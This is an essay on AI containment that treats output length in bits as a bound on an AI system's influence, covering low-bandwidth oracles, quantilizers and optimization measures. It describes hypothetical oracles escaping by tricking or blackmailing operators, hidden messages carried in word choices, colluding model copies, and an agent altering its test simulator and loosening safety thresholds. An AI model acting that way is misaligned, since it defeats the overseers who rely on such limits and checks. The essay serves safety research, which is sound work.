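# Output bits as a limit on an AI system's influence over outcomes

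## The claim that n bits of output allow at most 2^n futures

An AI system with no robot body, money or internet connection still affects the world through its output, such as an answer or a piece of code that somebody runs. One way to limit that influence is to limit the length of the output. A system that can output only n bits has at most 2^n possible outputs, so in any given situation it can choose among at most 2^n futures. For example, a system that can answer only yes or no can choose between at most two futures.

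The limit appeals to people who worry about very capable AI because it doesn't depend on the system's goals or abilities. Engineers who rely on a system's good intentions or its weakness have to verify them, but they can count its possible outputs without knowing what it wants or how capable it is. Even a superintelligent system with terrible goals has just two possible outputs if it can only answer yes or no.

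The arithmetic is correct, and the proof takes a few lines. Judging how much safety follows from it is much harder, because the number of possible futures doesn't determine how bad the worst one is.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea grew out of work on oracles, which are AI systems that people allow only to answer questions. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) then examined at length how to confine an oracle physically, how it might win over its keepers, and which questions would be safe to ask. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

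In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box, so that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. It might still trick, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers with subtle side effects that eventually lead to its release. The paper mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle player got out surprisingly often. Since nobody knows how capable future systems will be, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants only to escape and at least one available output would bring that about, so the oracle gives that output.

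An obvious remedy, then, is to shorten the menu of possible outputs until the dangerous one is no longer on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a system with such a menu a low-bandwidth oracle. In its extreme form, it answers a single question with yes or no. Some writers now use "output boxing" for any attempt to contain an AI by restricting its output, in contrast to "input boxing", which restricts what it can learn.

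The proposal still draws criticism. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 paper for the view that isolating a misaligned oracle gives little safety, a harsher verdict than the one in the 2012 paper's abstract. The 2026 paper also raises the problem that an oracle's advice can change the events it is about. Any attempt to count futures therefore has to treat the output as a cause and the futures as its possible effects.

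### Bits, outputs and futures

A bit is the amount of choice in one yes/no answer. Two answers allow four combinations, three allow eight, and n allow 2^n. An n-bit output is therefore one chosen from 2^n possibilities, whether these are strings of zeros and ones or positions of a dial. The number of bits can be fractional, so a choice among three items is about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three. Twenty bits allow about a million outputs, and 266 bits allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A plain-text message of 34 characters takes up more than 266 bits of storage, so a limit on output restricts very little unless the output is very short.

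A future is the whole course of events that follows an output, given the state of the world when the system gave it. Suppose a city's engineers ask a system whether to close a bridge for inspection and will follow its answer. The answer "yes" leads to one future and "no" to another. These futures differ in whether the bridge closes and in thousands of other ways, such as who arrives late for work and which shops lose trade, but there are still only two of them.

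In a larger example, a laboratory has a list of 1,024 chemical compounds, numbered from 0 to 1,023, and its chemists can make any of them. An AI system studies the list and outputs one number, and the chemists make that compound. Since 1,024 is 2^10, this is a 10-bit output. (Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a question with 1,024 possible answers.) The chemists are looking for a drug against a certain infection. Eight of the compounds would cure it, and one, number 611, would pass the laboratory's safety tests and then slowly poison the patients. The rest would have little effect. The chemists know none of this, but the system might.

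### The proof

The claim is about a fixed state of the world at the moment the system gives its output. The state is everything except the output, including the laboratory, the chemists' habits, the weather, and the contents of every other computer.

From that state, each output i in the list leads to one future, f(i).

There are at most 2^n possible n-bit outputs, and from a given state of the world each leads to one future, so the output selects among at most 2^n futures. This is the counting bound. There may be fewer futures than outputs, since two outputs can lead to the same future, as when faulty software discards the number before anyone or anything has read it.

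If the world contains real randomness, the same output from the same state could lead to different futures. One way to repair the proof is to include in the state how each chance event would turn out after each output, so that each output again leads to one future. The other is to count probability distributions instead of futures. Each output gives one distribution over what happens next, so there are at most 2^n distributions.

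The bound holds at any later time. If compound 611 ruins a company, and this changes an election and many other things after it, there are still at most 1,024 futures a century later, however much they differ. Someone may also sort the futures into outcomes, which are classes of futures they choose to treat as the same, such as "the patients recover". This doesn't raise the number, because sorting can only merge futures.

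The bound holds for any system because it does not depend on the system's intelligence or motives. It does require the output to be the system's only influence on the world. A system that can also vary how long it takes to answer, or decline to answer, has more possible outputs than the n bits account for. The bound also requires the state of the world to be the same for every output counted.

### What the count leaves open

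Even a small number of possible futures can differ enormously. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it takes one bit. In the laboratory, the count is 1,024 whether the list contains harmless dyes or nerve agents. The people who draw up the list and act on the choice largely determine how much depends on it, and they can make a one-bit answer as consequential as they like.

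The counting bound is the same whether or not the system knows which output leads to which outcome. Suppose it outputs 611. If it did so because it foresaw the poisoning and wanted it, it steered, meaning it deliberately made a chosen outcome more likely. If it picked a number at random, with no idea what any of the compounds would do, the patients are just as ill, but the poisoning had one chance in 1,024 of happening. Here the gap between the bound and the system's actual steering favors safety, because a system that predicts outcomes poorly may steer far less than 2^n allows.

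The state of the world also varies, which can raise the number of possible futures above 2^n. Suppose the bridge in the earlier example may have a hidden crack. If the bridge is sound, "yes" leads to a needless closure and "no" to an ordinary day. If it is cracked, "yes" leads to a repair and "no" to a collapse. A one-bit output therefore allows four futures, two for each state, and with a thousand possible states there could be two thousand. So 2^n limits the number of futures a system can choose between in each state, not the total number it may influence over its working life. A system that can tell which state it is in can choose well or badly every time, so one bit is enough to save every cracked bridge or to let every one fall.

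### Bits of output and bits of optimization

People also use bits to measure how strongly a system has pushed events toward what it prefers, and this measure is easy to confuse with the number of bits the system puts out. The claim that a system with ten bits of output achieves at most ten bits' worth of what it wants needs an argument, and in some circumstances it is false.

The measure comes from Yudkowsky's post. It uses the probability p that, without the system's efforts, the outcome would have been at least as good, by the system's preferences, as the one that actually happened. The optimization, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. Hitting a one-in-a-million target counts as about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion target as about 40. Yudkowsky takes logarithms because optimized results are usually far rarer than that. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random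 a trillion times would still not get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

A figure for bits of optimization is meaningful only if we specify whose preferences it refers to. In the laboratory, suppose the system wants a cure, as the chemists do, and we measure it against a random pick from the list. Eight of the 1,024 compounds would cure the infection, so p is 1/128, and a system that picks one of them achieves log2(128), or 7 bits of optimization, with a 10-bit output. A hostile system that wants the poison and picks 611 achieves 10 bits, because only one compound in 1,024 serves its purpose. By the chemists' ranking, the same choice scores zero, because 611 is the worst compound on the list and every possible pick would have been at least as good.

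Neither figure exceeds ten, and neither can when the comparison is with a random pick. In a fixed state of the world, a uniformly random n-bit output has at least a 1 in 2^n chance of leading to the same outcome as the system's output. So an n-bit output makes an outcome at most 2^n times as likely as a uniformly random output would, which is the probability bound.

But random picking may be the wrong baseline. Suppose that without the system the chemists would have used their own judgment, and would have had a one-in-a-billion chance of making number 611 because their textbooks warn against compounds of that type. Against that baseline, a hostile system that gets them to make it has achieved about 30 bits of optimization with 10 bits of output. The other 20 bits come from the chemists, who have agreed to make whatever compound the system names, even one they would almost never have chosen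 themselves.

Yudkowsky asks only for some "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", which leaves the choice of baseline to whoever does the measuring. He also warns in the post that much depends on that choice. A solution that seems obvious to a human will seem probable, and so will count for few bits by that person's measure, even if a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding it. He adds that nobody will be able to calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

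One reader complained in the comments that the measure ignores the number of attempts a search took and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Ignoring the number of attempts is not a problem for safety, since a poisoned patient is no better off if the system worked hard to find the poison. The dependence on problem size is a more serious objection. Adding 1,024 useless compounds to the laboratory's list would raise a successful cure from 7 bits to 8, although the patients would get the same drug. A figure in bits is therefore a poor guide to how much good or harm a system has done.

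### The order of the remaining questions

Nobody can judge whether ten bits is short enough for this laboratory without first settling which results would be unacceptable and how likely they would be if the chemists chose at random, chose for themselves, or made nothing.

The next step is to count the bits, including any that nobody meant to allow. The total is more than ten if the system can delay its answer or refuse to give one, or if the chemists ask another question every morning.

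The checker should then trace what people and machines do with the number once it leaves the system. A chemist who makes one gram and locks it in a cupboard creates a very different set of futures from a factory that starts production automatically. The laboratory can change this part of the chain more easily than any other.

Foresight is harder to estimate, so it makes sense for the checker to find out first whether it matters. If no compound on the list could do serious harm in anybody's hands, the system's ability to predict makes no difference. Otherwise, the checker has to ask whether the system could have known which compound was dangerous, and how sure it could have been of what the chemists would do next.

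The last factor is chaos, the exponential growth of small differences, in the processes that connect the output to the outcome. Chaos can make the outcome impossible for the system to predict. If the system can observe what happens and intervene again, chaos can also mean that very small interventions are enough to steer the outcome.

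## Choosing the outcomes and the comparison case

To turn the counting bound into a statement about harm, someone has to decide which harm matters, describe it as an outcome, and estimate how often a randomly chosen output would lead to it, after which the calculation is short.

### Deriving the probability bound

Call the harmful outcome E. In the laboratory, E might be "a compound from the list kills a patient". Write P(E | o) for the chance of E if the system gives output o. The system follows some strategy, which means that it gives each output with a certain probability (possibly 100% for a single output). The chance of E is then a weighted average:

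P(E) = the sum, over all outputs o, of (the probability that the system gives o) × P(E | o)

No weight is larger than 1, so replacing every weight with 1 can only raise the total:

P(E) ≤ the sum, over all outputs o, of P(E | o)

A uniformly random output gives each o with probability 1/2^n, so its chance of causing E is that same sum divided by 2^n. It follows that

P(E) ≤ 2^n × P(E | a random output)

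The argument still holds if the state of the world varies and the system can see it but the chemists can't. The inequality holds within each state, so it also holds for the average over states, provided the random pick doesn't depend on the state. Better foresight can therefore bring a system closer to the bound, but it can't take the system past it.

The right-hand side is the average number of harmful outputs on the list, averaged over everything the checker is unsure about. With exactly one poison among the laboratory's 1,024 compounds, the bound is 100%. This is correct because a hostile system that recognizes the poison can name it every time. The bound is reassuring only when the average is well below one, so that the list probably contains no harmful output.

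Suppose instead that the chemists don't know whether their list contains a poison, but have good evidence that a random pick from such lists does serious harm one time in a million. With 10 bits, the bound on the probability of serious harm is 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With 15 bits it is about 3.3%. With 20 bits it is 105%, so it no longer limits anything. A laboratory that will accept a risk of one in 10,000 should therefore have at most 100 compounds on its list, or about 6.6 bits.

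Padding the list with inert compounds doesn't change the bound. If the chemists add 1,024 of them, the output grows to 11 bits, but a random pick becomes half as likely to do harm.

The one-in-a-million figure is hard to establish. The chemists would need to try about three million random compounds, and see no harm from any of them, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. A thousand harmless trials would support only a rate below about 0.3%, and at that rate the bound passes 100% before the list reaches 350 compounds. Most checkers can't measure a one-in-a-million rate, so they will have to argue for it from what they know about the options.

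### Which harm to count

The outcome a system is aiming for is often the wrong one to put into the formula. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) to power an endless check that the coin is really gone. Measured by its goal, the AI has achieved about one bit of optimization, since the coin would have landed tails half the time anyway. That measure leaves out almost everything people would object to.

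So E should be the harm that people fear, defined neither too narrowly nor too broadly. "Compound 611 poisons a patient" is too narrow because it leaves out the poisons nobody has thought of. "A patient dies within a year" is too broad because some patients die whatever the chemists make. If 2% of patients would die after a random pick, the bound passes 100% at six bits, even if every compound on the list is harmless. "A compound from the list kills a patient" avoids both problems, but it requires a way to tell which deaths the compound caused.

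Probabilities also don't reflect severity, such as the difference in harm between one poisoned patient and an epidemic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several ways to measure optimization, describes an attempt to include how good or bad each outcome is, measured by how much better it is than the worst one. But adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with no chance of happening could push any system's score arbitrarily close to zero, because nearly all the credit then went to avoiding that outcome.

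A limit on harm is easier to get, because the derivation above works for any quantity that can't be negative, including the cost of the damage. If a random pick from the list causes $50 of damage on average, a 10-bit output causes at most $51,200 on average, whatever the system's strategy. This limit covers small and large harms together, but it requires someone to have put a price on the large ones.

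### Treating a random output like the system's own

The derivation uses the same P(E | o) for the system's output and for the random one, so it assumes that "611" has the same consequences whether it came from the AI or from a lottery machine. That is true if a program reads the number and starts a production line, but much less likely to be true if a person reads it.

Suppose the chemists put randomly chosen compounds through two years of toxicity tests and find that the harm rate is one in a million. They then install a system with an excellent reputation and give its first suggestion to patients without testing it. The tests had been catching most of the poisons, so the relevant rate is now the one for untested compounds, perhaps one in 10,000. At 10 bits, this raises the bound from about 0.1% to about 10%, although neither the list nor the length of the output has changed.

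A fair estimate therefore needs random outputs that the chemists believe came from the system. A laboratory can run this test with mice, or have the chemists write down what they would do with each number. It should repeat the test occasionally, because people check less after a year of good answers than they did in the first week.

### Random output, human answer or silence

Laboratories don't choose drugs at random, so a random output is a poor description of what would happen without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a "default" distribution over outcomes, meaning what we expect if we do nothing or take some default action. These two cases can be very different, and the choice between them can completely change a system's score.

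In the cracked bridge example, the engineers ask whether to close the bridge for inspection, and a hostile system answers "no". The bridge stays open and collapses. Suppose the engineers would have found the crack nine times out of ten if left to themselves, but nobody would have inspected the bridge if they had been told to wait for an answer that never came.

| Comparison case | Chance of collapse in that case | Effect of the system's "no" | Optimization toward collapse |
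|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | twice as likely | 1 bit |
| Engineers' own judgment | 10% | ten times as likely | about 3.3 bits |
| Silence, and nobody inspects | 100% | no change | 0 bits |

The one-bit limit applies only to the first row. An accident inquiry would probably focus on the second, since the engineers would usually have saved the bridge. The system looks blameless in the third row, but only because nobody under that arrangement looks at bridges unless told to.

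Using silence as the comparison case can also produce the opposite result. If the laboratory makes nothing unless the system names a compound, the chance of a poisoning from the list without the system is zero. Any chance of one with the system then makes the system's score infinite.

An online game is a larger example of the same problem. Suppose the game accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs a second and somebody plays for an hour, sending 36 million bits. With random key presses, any outcome the player achieves would have had a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. But if the comparison case is a game with nobody at the keyboard, even one key press had no chance of happening. A compromise is to compare the player with a statistical model of how people play when they aren't trying very hard. This gives a finite score, but the score depends on the model.

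The probability bound is useful because people can investigate the harm rate of a random pick without knowing anything about the system's goals, and the bound converts that rate into a limit on what a hostile system could do. The mathematics is trivial, since a random pick gives every output some chance, including whatever the system picks. A baseline of human answers loses part of this advantage. The multiplier is then the largest ratio between the system's probability of giving an output and the humans' probability of giving it. For compound 611, which the chemists would almost never have chosen, that ratio can reach a billion. Designs such as quantilizers, which sample from the better end of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best option, work by capping this ratio.

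Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to defaults in general. One noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score can depend mostly on where the agent is. The commenter argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking minds by power, but it matters less to someone checking one laboratory, who can calculate the figures for more than one comparison case.

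Comparing the system with the chemists working alone is worthwhile, because a limit measured against random outputs isn't enough to decide whether the laboratory should use the system at all. If the chemists alone would poison somebody one time in a million, a system that meets the 0.1% bound could still be a thousand times more dangerous than they are.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle try to remove harmful options in advance, instead of estimating how often a randomly chosen one would do harm. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the operators write a list of allowable answers, L, and make sure that nothing on it could lead to the oracle's escape. If they want free-form answers, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could lead to escape, and allow only shorter messages.

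The list is much the better option where it is practical, because somebody reads every entry and thinks about what would follow from it. The second version has no such review, so safety depends on the estimate of K, which is hard to make for a system that may know more about persuasion than its operators do.

Reviewers make mistakes, and the probability bound shows how many the design can tolerate. If each entry that passes review still has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, a list of 1,024 has at most about a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous one. This holds even if the mistakes share a cause, such as a kind of toxicity that no reviewer knows about, because the sum of the chances is an upper limit whether or not the mistakes are independent.

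The question consists of the list and a reward. In the paper's example, the list contains companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose stock will do best over the next week. A week later the operators rank the companies by performance and give the oracle a reward of (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it named. The reward is 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming the worst. A sufficiently intelligent oracle might work out what the operators want without being told, so the operators could even ask for things they can recognize but can't define.

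Armstrong and O'Rourke must also assume that the oracle is episodic, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that optimized long-run reward could give a series of answers that were each safe but dangerous together. The design therefore loses some of the original appeal of counting bits, which was that the system's goals didn't matter.

Two oracles can cause the same trouble. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. In the laboratory, the first would name one of 32 shelves and the second one of 32 bottles on it. If the chemists can confirm that they have the right shelf before they ask about the bottle, Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem. But if they can judge the shelf only after trying the bottle, the two oracles can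 each supply half of a harmful answer, even if each half is on a list of safe messages.

The last difficulty is that people act on the answer, which can make it come true. If an oracle names a stock and investors buy it, the price rises and the oracle gets its reward. Every company on the list may be harmless, but the oracle would still be deciding which of them prospers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", where the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves a blank. "Which compound cures this infection?" qualifies, since naming a compound doesn't change its chemistry. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely by naming it.

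### Looking for useful questions

A yes/no answer from a superintelligent system is of little use if nobody can think of a good question for it. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions. Of this, $350 was for questions to the low-bandwidth oracle and $350 for questions to a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. The remaining $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

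In Armstrong's example, an oracle picks one from a list of a million possible AI safety projects. The operators pick another at random and fund both for a year. The oracle earns its reward if its project does better. The random pick gives the operators something to judge the oracle's choice against.

Many entrants overlooked how much work the people asking such a question must do. They proposed asking which global risk people neglect, or whether the oracle could be trusted. Armstrong kept replying that using a low-bandwidth oracle requires a list of possible answers and a way to check them. He eventually added a rule requiring entrants to say how long each episode lasts and how they would score the outcome.

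*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. William_S's entry uses the oracle to criticize plans for building a safe AI. The planners list lines of thought about what might be wrong with their plan. The oracle picks one, the planners pick another at random, and they spend some time on both. The oracle earns its reward if they find its choice more useful than the random one. Wei_Dai's entry uses the oracle to detect crime. The oracle names a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history, and investigators search it. If they find enough evidence, they search the suspects more thoroughly, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be.

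Both use the oracle to point people to something they can then examine for themselves. Another entry did the same by asking the oracle for the location and type of the worst bug in a program. This seems the most promising use of a short output, because pointing to something takes few bits and people check the answer themselves.

An answer can take more bits than it appears to, though. The Earth's land surface contains about 1.5 trillion ten-meter squares, so the crime oracle needs about 40 bits to name one, and more to specify a basement. Nobody can review that many possible answers. The design has to rely on the investigators, since a wrong answer usually leads only to a fruitless search. An entry on natural disasters allowed a much longer output, which was less obvious. The question was which neighborhoods to evacuate, and any set of neighborhoods was an allowable answer, so a city with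 300 neighborhoods would need a 300-bit output.

Scoring the oracle's answers also causes problems. One entrant wanted the oracle to find the paragraph of a safety proposal most worth studying, but admitted that it would learn to provide apparent insight instead of actual insight. Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure actual insight. Wei_Dai also suggested letting the oracle choose from a list of actions and rewarding it for good consequences. Another participant objected that if a hostile AI were about to arise and one of the actions would stop it, the oracle would have a reason to recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward. This problem could arise even if the list had only two actions.

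### When random outputs are dangerous

The probability bound is useful only if a random output seldom does serious harm. People tend to assume this because random behavior is incompetent and incompetence rarely causes a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) modeled this intuition mathematically. They study a system that pursues a fixed goal, defined by outcomes, that only approximates what its designer wants. They compare it with an "uninformed policy", one that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences, such as an untrained neural network. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and stay there, and a coding agent that takes random actions on a power company's software will probably never get a change accepted.

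Suppose instead that the power company uses a capable agent and rewards it for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

According to the paper's main theorem, an agent's goal must contain at least D/a bits of information about the designer's preferences to be safe. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome on purpose, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D is a KL divergence, a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it grows as the safety threshold rises above the result of pursuing a random goal. For example, if the threshold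 is 0.5, the result of a random goal is 0.001, and a is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits. The theorem divides by a because any particular safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the goal has to identify a great many alternatives. These bits go from the designer to the system, and shortening the system's output doesn't supply them.

The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is untrue of human preferences. A second theorem lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. Their argument depends on the groups being about as hard to reach as the single outcomes in them. If a group were as broad as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", and a capable agent could nearly always reach it, then *a* would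 be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to about 4 bits.

For a limit on output, the most important feature of the model is that it assumes the safety of random behavior. In the paper's simplest case, each policy leads to a safe outcome with a fixed probability, which Marklund and colleagues set higher than the probability that a random outcome is safe. They also define catastrophe as a result below a threshold that can't exceed the average result of the best uninformed policy. That policy therefore can't be catastrophic on average. The assumption is plausible for the robot and the power company, but anyone using it in a laboratory has to argue for it again.

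Even where it holds, an average can hide a rare but severe harm. The paper rates outcomes from −1 to 1. Suppose a random action scores 0.9 almost every time but causes the worst possible outcome one time in a thousand. The average is still about 0.898, which looks very safe. With a 10-bit output, however, the bound on the probability of that worst outcome is above 100%.

Marklund and colleagues have a more encouraging result about restraint, here a penalty for departing from uninformed behavior. Like a limit on output, the penalty keeps the system close to what a random choice would do. However little information the goal can contain, some combination of goal and penalty strength lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not show how to find that combination.

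The assumption often fails when every option on the menu works. Random keystrokes sent to a power company produce nonsense, but if the company gives its control room 1,024 numbered commands, each of which switches a real piece of equipment, every random number is a valid command. The usual way to shorten an output is to replace free text with a numbered list of competent plans, which cuts the output from hundreds of bits to ten but also makes a random pick far more likely to do something.

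It also fails when only a few responses are acceptable. One contest entry explicitly assumed that random picks from its list would be safe, then gave programs meant to predict a sequence well as a counterexample. People who work hard at it might find a safe program, but a random pick won't be safe. Similarly, most random settings of an aircraft's controls on final approach will crash it. With the cracked bridge, a coin toss leads to a collapse half the time. At that harm rate, the bound reaches 100% at a single bit, which is the shortest output that offers a choice, so shortening the output can't help.

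## Counting the bits a system puts out

The probability bound multiplies the harm rate of a random output by 2^n, where n is the number of output bits. This number is the base-2 logarithm of how many outputs people or machines outside the system could respond to differently. Missing one bit halves the bound, and missing ten makes it about a thousand times too low.

### Fixed formats

A yes/no answer is one bit. If the system can also refuse to answer, it has three possible outputs, or about 1.58 bits, and the bound is three times the harm rate of a random output instead of twice. A choice from a list of k items is log2 k bits, and the option to refuse makes it log2(k + 1). For the laboratory's 1,024 compounds, that option adds only about a thousandth of a bit, so it matters mostly when the list is short.

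When an output has several parts, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. Suppose the bridge engineers want a whole-number confidence level from 0 to 100% along with the yes or no. The system then has 2 × 101 = 202 possible outputs, or about 7.7 bits. The seemingly minor confidence level accounts for about 6.7 of those bits. Replacing the percentage with a choice between "sure" and "unsure" reduces the total to two bits.

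Timing adds bits in the same way. If the system has a minute to answer yes or no, and the engineers can see in which second the answer arrived, it has 120 possible outputs, or 6.9 bits. Software that holds every answer until the minute is up reduces this to one bit. A limit of "up to ten bits" allows almost eleven, because there are 2,047 strings of at most ten bits, compared with 1,024 of exactly ten.

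The count includes only the output that gets out. If the system writes 500 words about the compounds, and a simple program passes on the compound number and deletes everything else, the chemists receive ten bits. If a chemist reads the 500 words, even out of curiosity, the count has to include them.

### Free text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,800 bits.

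Ordinary text carries far fewer bits per token than a model's vocabulary allows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) calculates how many bits language models need to encode each token of real text, given the text before it. One of the models has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which allows at most 16.6 bits per token, and its tokens average 4.8 characters on a large collection of web pages. Once a model had seen thousands of characters of such text, it needed under half a bit per character, or less than 2.4 bits per token. That number was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain. Poems took more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles.

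The number of bits needed to encode an output also depends on the model used to predict it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should compare models by how well they compress text, reports a log-perplexity (a measure of the average encoded length per token) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model. The recent model would therefore need about 23% fewer bits to encode the same files. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) says that the test data came from OpenAI's own codebase and was the same for all 13 models. It also finds that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A checker who used compressed size as the bit count would get a smaller count for the same text as models improved, even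 though the system writing it was still as free to choose its output.

Neither figure measures how much freedom the system has. The ceiling is too high because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, which the chemists would throw away. The information content can be too low because it describes what ordinary writers produce on average, and a system with a purpose doesn't have to write like them. For example, a system might give the same 500-token report every time. The report would contain no information for anyone who knows this, but the system might have selected it from an enormous number of possible reports because it would do the most damage.

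The number of bits depends on how many different texts the readers would accept and act on. Suppose a report recommends a compound and contains 30 places where two wordings would do equally well, such as "about" and "roughly". That makes over a billion versions, or 30 bits on top of the ten that name the compound. The chemists will treat all the versions alike, but if another computer program also reads the report, the 30 bits could carry a message to it. Copying only the compound number into a standard form removes the 30 extra bits.

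Nobody can count the acceptable versions of a realistic answer, but even at the low estimate of 2.4 bits per token, nine tokens carry more than 20 bits. That is enough to raise the bound on a one-in-a-million harm rate to 100%, so for anything longer than a short phrase, the operators need a fixed format or some other way to limit the system's choice.

### Many answers and many users

A system that gives an n-bit answer on each of T days can produce 2^(nT) different sequences of answers, so the bound for the whole period is 2^(nT) times the chance that a random sequence does harm. One yes/no answer a day adds up to 365 bits in a year, and 2^365 is about 10^110. If a random sequence does serious harm one time in a million, the bound passes 100% on day 20 with yes/no answers and on day 2 with the laboratory's 10-bit answers.

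Adding up the bits in separate answers is the right calculation when the answers can be combined. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to pick one item from a list of a million. If chemists ask the system every morning whether the best compound is in the first half of the remaining list, the system will have picked one compound from the whole list in under three weeks, even though each answer only halved what remained.

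When each answer can do harm only by itself, the daily risks add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a random answer has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm on any given day. A yes/no system then has at most a two-in-a-million chance of doing harm each day and a 0.073% chance over a year. For the laboratory's 10-bit answers, the limits are about 0.1% a day and 37% over a year. These figures hold only if the harm rate for random answers stays at one in a million, even after a run of good answers has made the chemists less careful.

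The low-bandwidth design requires an episodic oracle, which has no incentive to use one answer to prepare for a later one. Its answers could still combine by accident.

Many users can create the same problem in a single day. Suppose a navigation service uses copies of one model to tell 10,000 drivers whether to take the bridge or the tunnel. If the answers were random, about 5,000 drivers would take the bridge, and the chance that more than 6,000 would is less than 1 in 2^290. If every copy outputs "bridge", 10,000 cars arrive and traffic stops. Each driver received at most one bit, but the copies together put out 10,000, so the bound doesn't rule this out. The copies don't need to communicate to do this, because whatever leads one of them to output "bridge" will probably lead the others to output it too.

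The service could instead give every driver the same answer, which would reduce the total to one bit. But a single coin toss for all 10,000 drivers would jam the bridge half the time. This would raise the harm rate of a random output to 50%, so the bound would still be useless.

A checker should add up the bits that can contribute to the particular harm. For a wrong diagnosis, those may be the bits in one patient's conversation. For a run on a bank, they are the bits in every answer the model gives to anyone with an account there. A service that answers a million yes/no questions a day puts out 365 million bits a year.

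### Quantilizers

Long answers are useful, so several proposals allow long text but limit how far the system can depart from a source that people already trust. In the simplest version, experienced chemists write 1,024 complete research plans and the system picks one. Each plan may run to 30 pages, but the system outputs only ten bits, and the chance that it picks a harmful plan is at most 1,024 times the chance that a given plan from these chemists is harmful.

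Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does something similar without a written list. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as an alternative to systems that always take the action with the highest expected score. The designer chooses a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

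The actions in that top fraction have a total probability of q under the original distribution. The quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to one. No action, and therefore no outcome, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of acting on the original distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In bits, the limit is log2(1/q), so a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has the same limit as a 10-bit output, even if each action is a book-length plan. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best strategies among those that guarantee this limit on expected cost.

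*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't be sure that any particular apple is safe. But a system that searches as hard as it can for the highest-scoring apple might end up choosing only among bad ones.

Repetition weakens the limit a quantilizer provides, as it weakens the limit from short outputs. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses a new action every day multiplies the limit by ten each day, for a factor of 10^365 over a year. If it chose a plan for the whole year at once, the factor would be ten, but the plan could respond to unexpected events only if it already contained instructions for them. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

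Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), citing Taylor, considers systems that optimize less strongly. It does not expect them to be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it would do no harm.

### What one free choice is worth

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Simon Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to approximate a quantilizer using an untrusted system. The operators have an oracle that is very good at finding answers that meet a stated goal, but may be pursuing a goal of its own. They add a requirement unrelated to either goal. A randomly chosen hash function, a formula that scrambles any text into a number, must turn the answer into a particular value.

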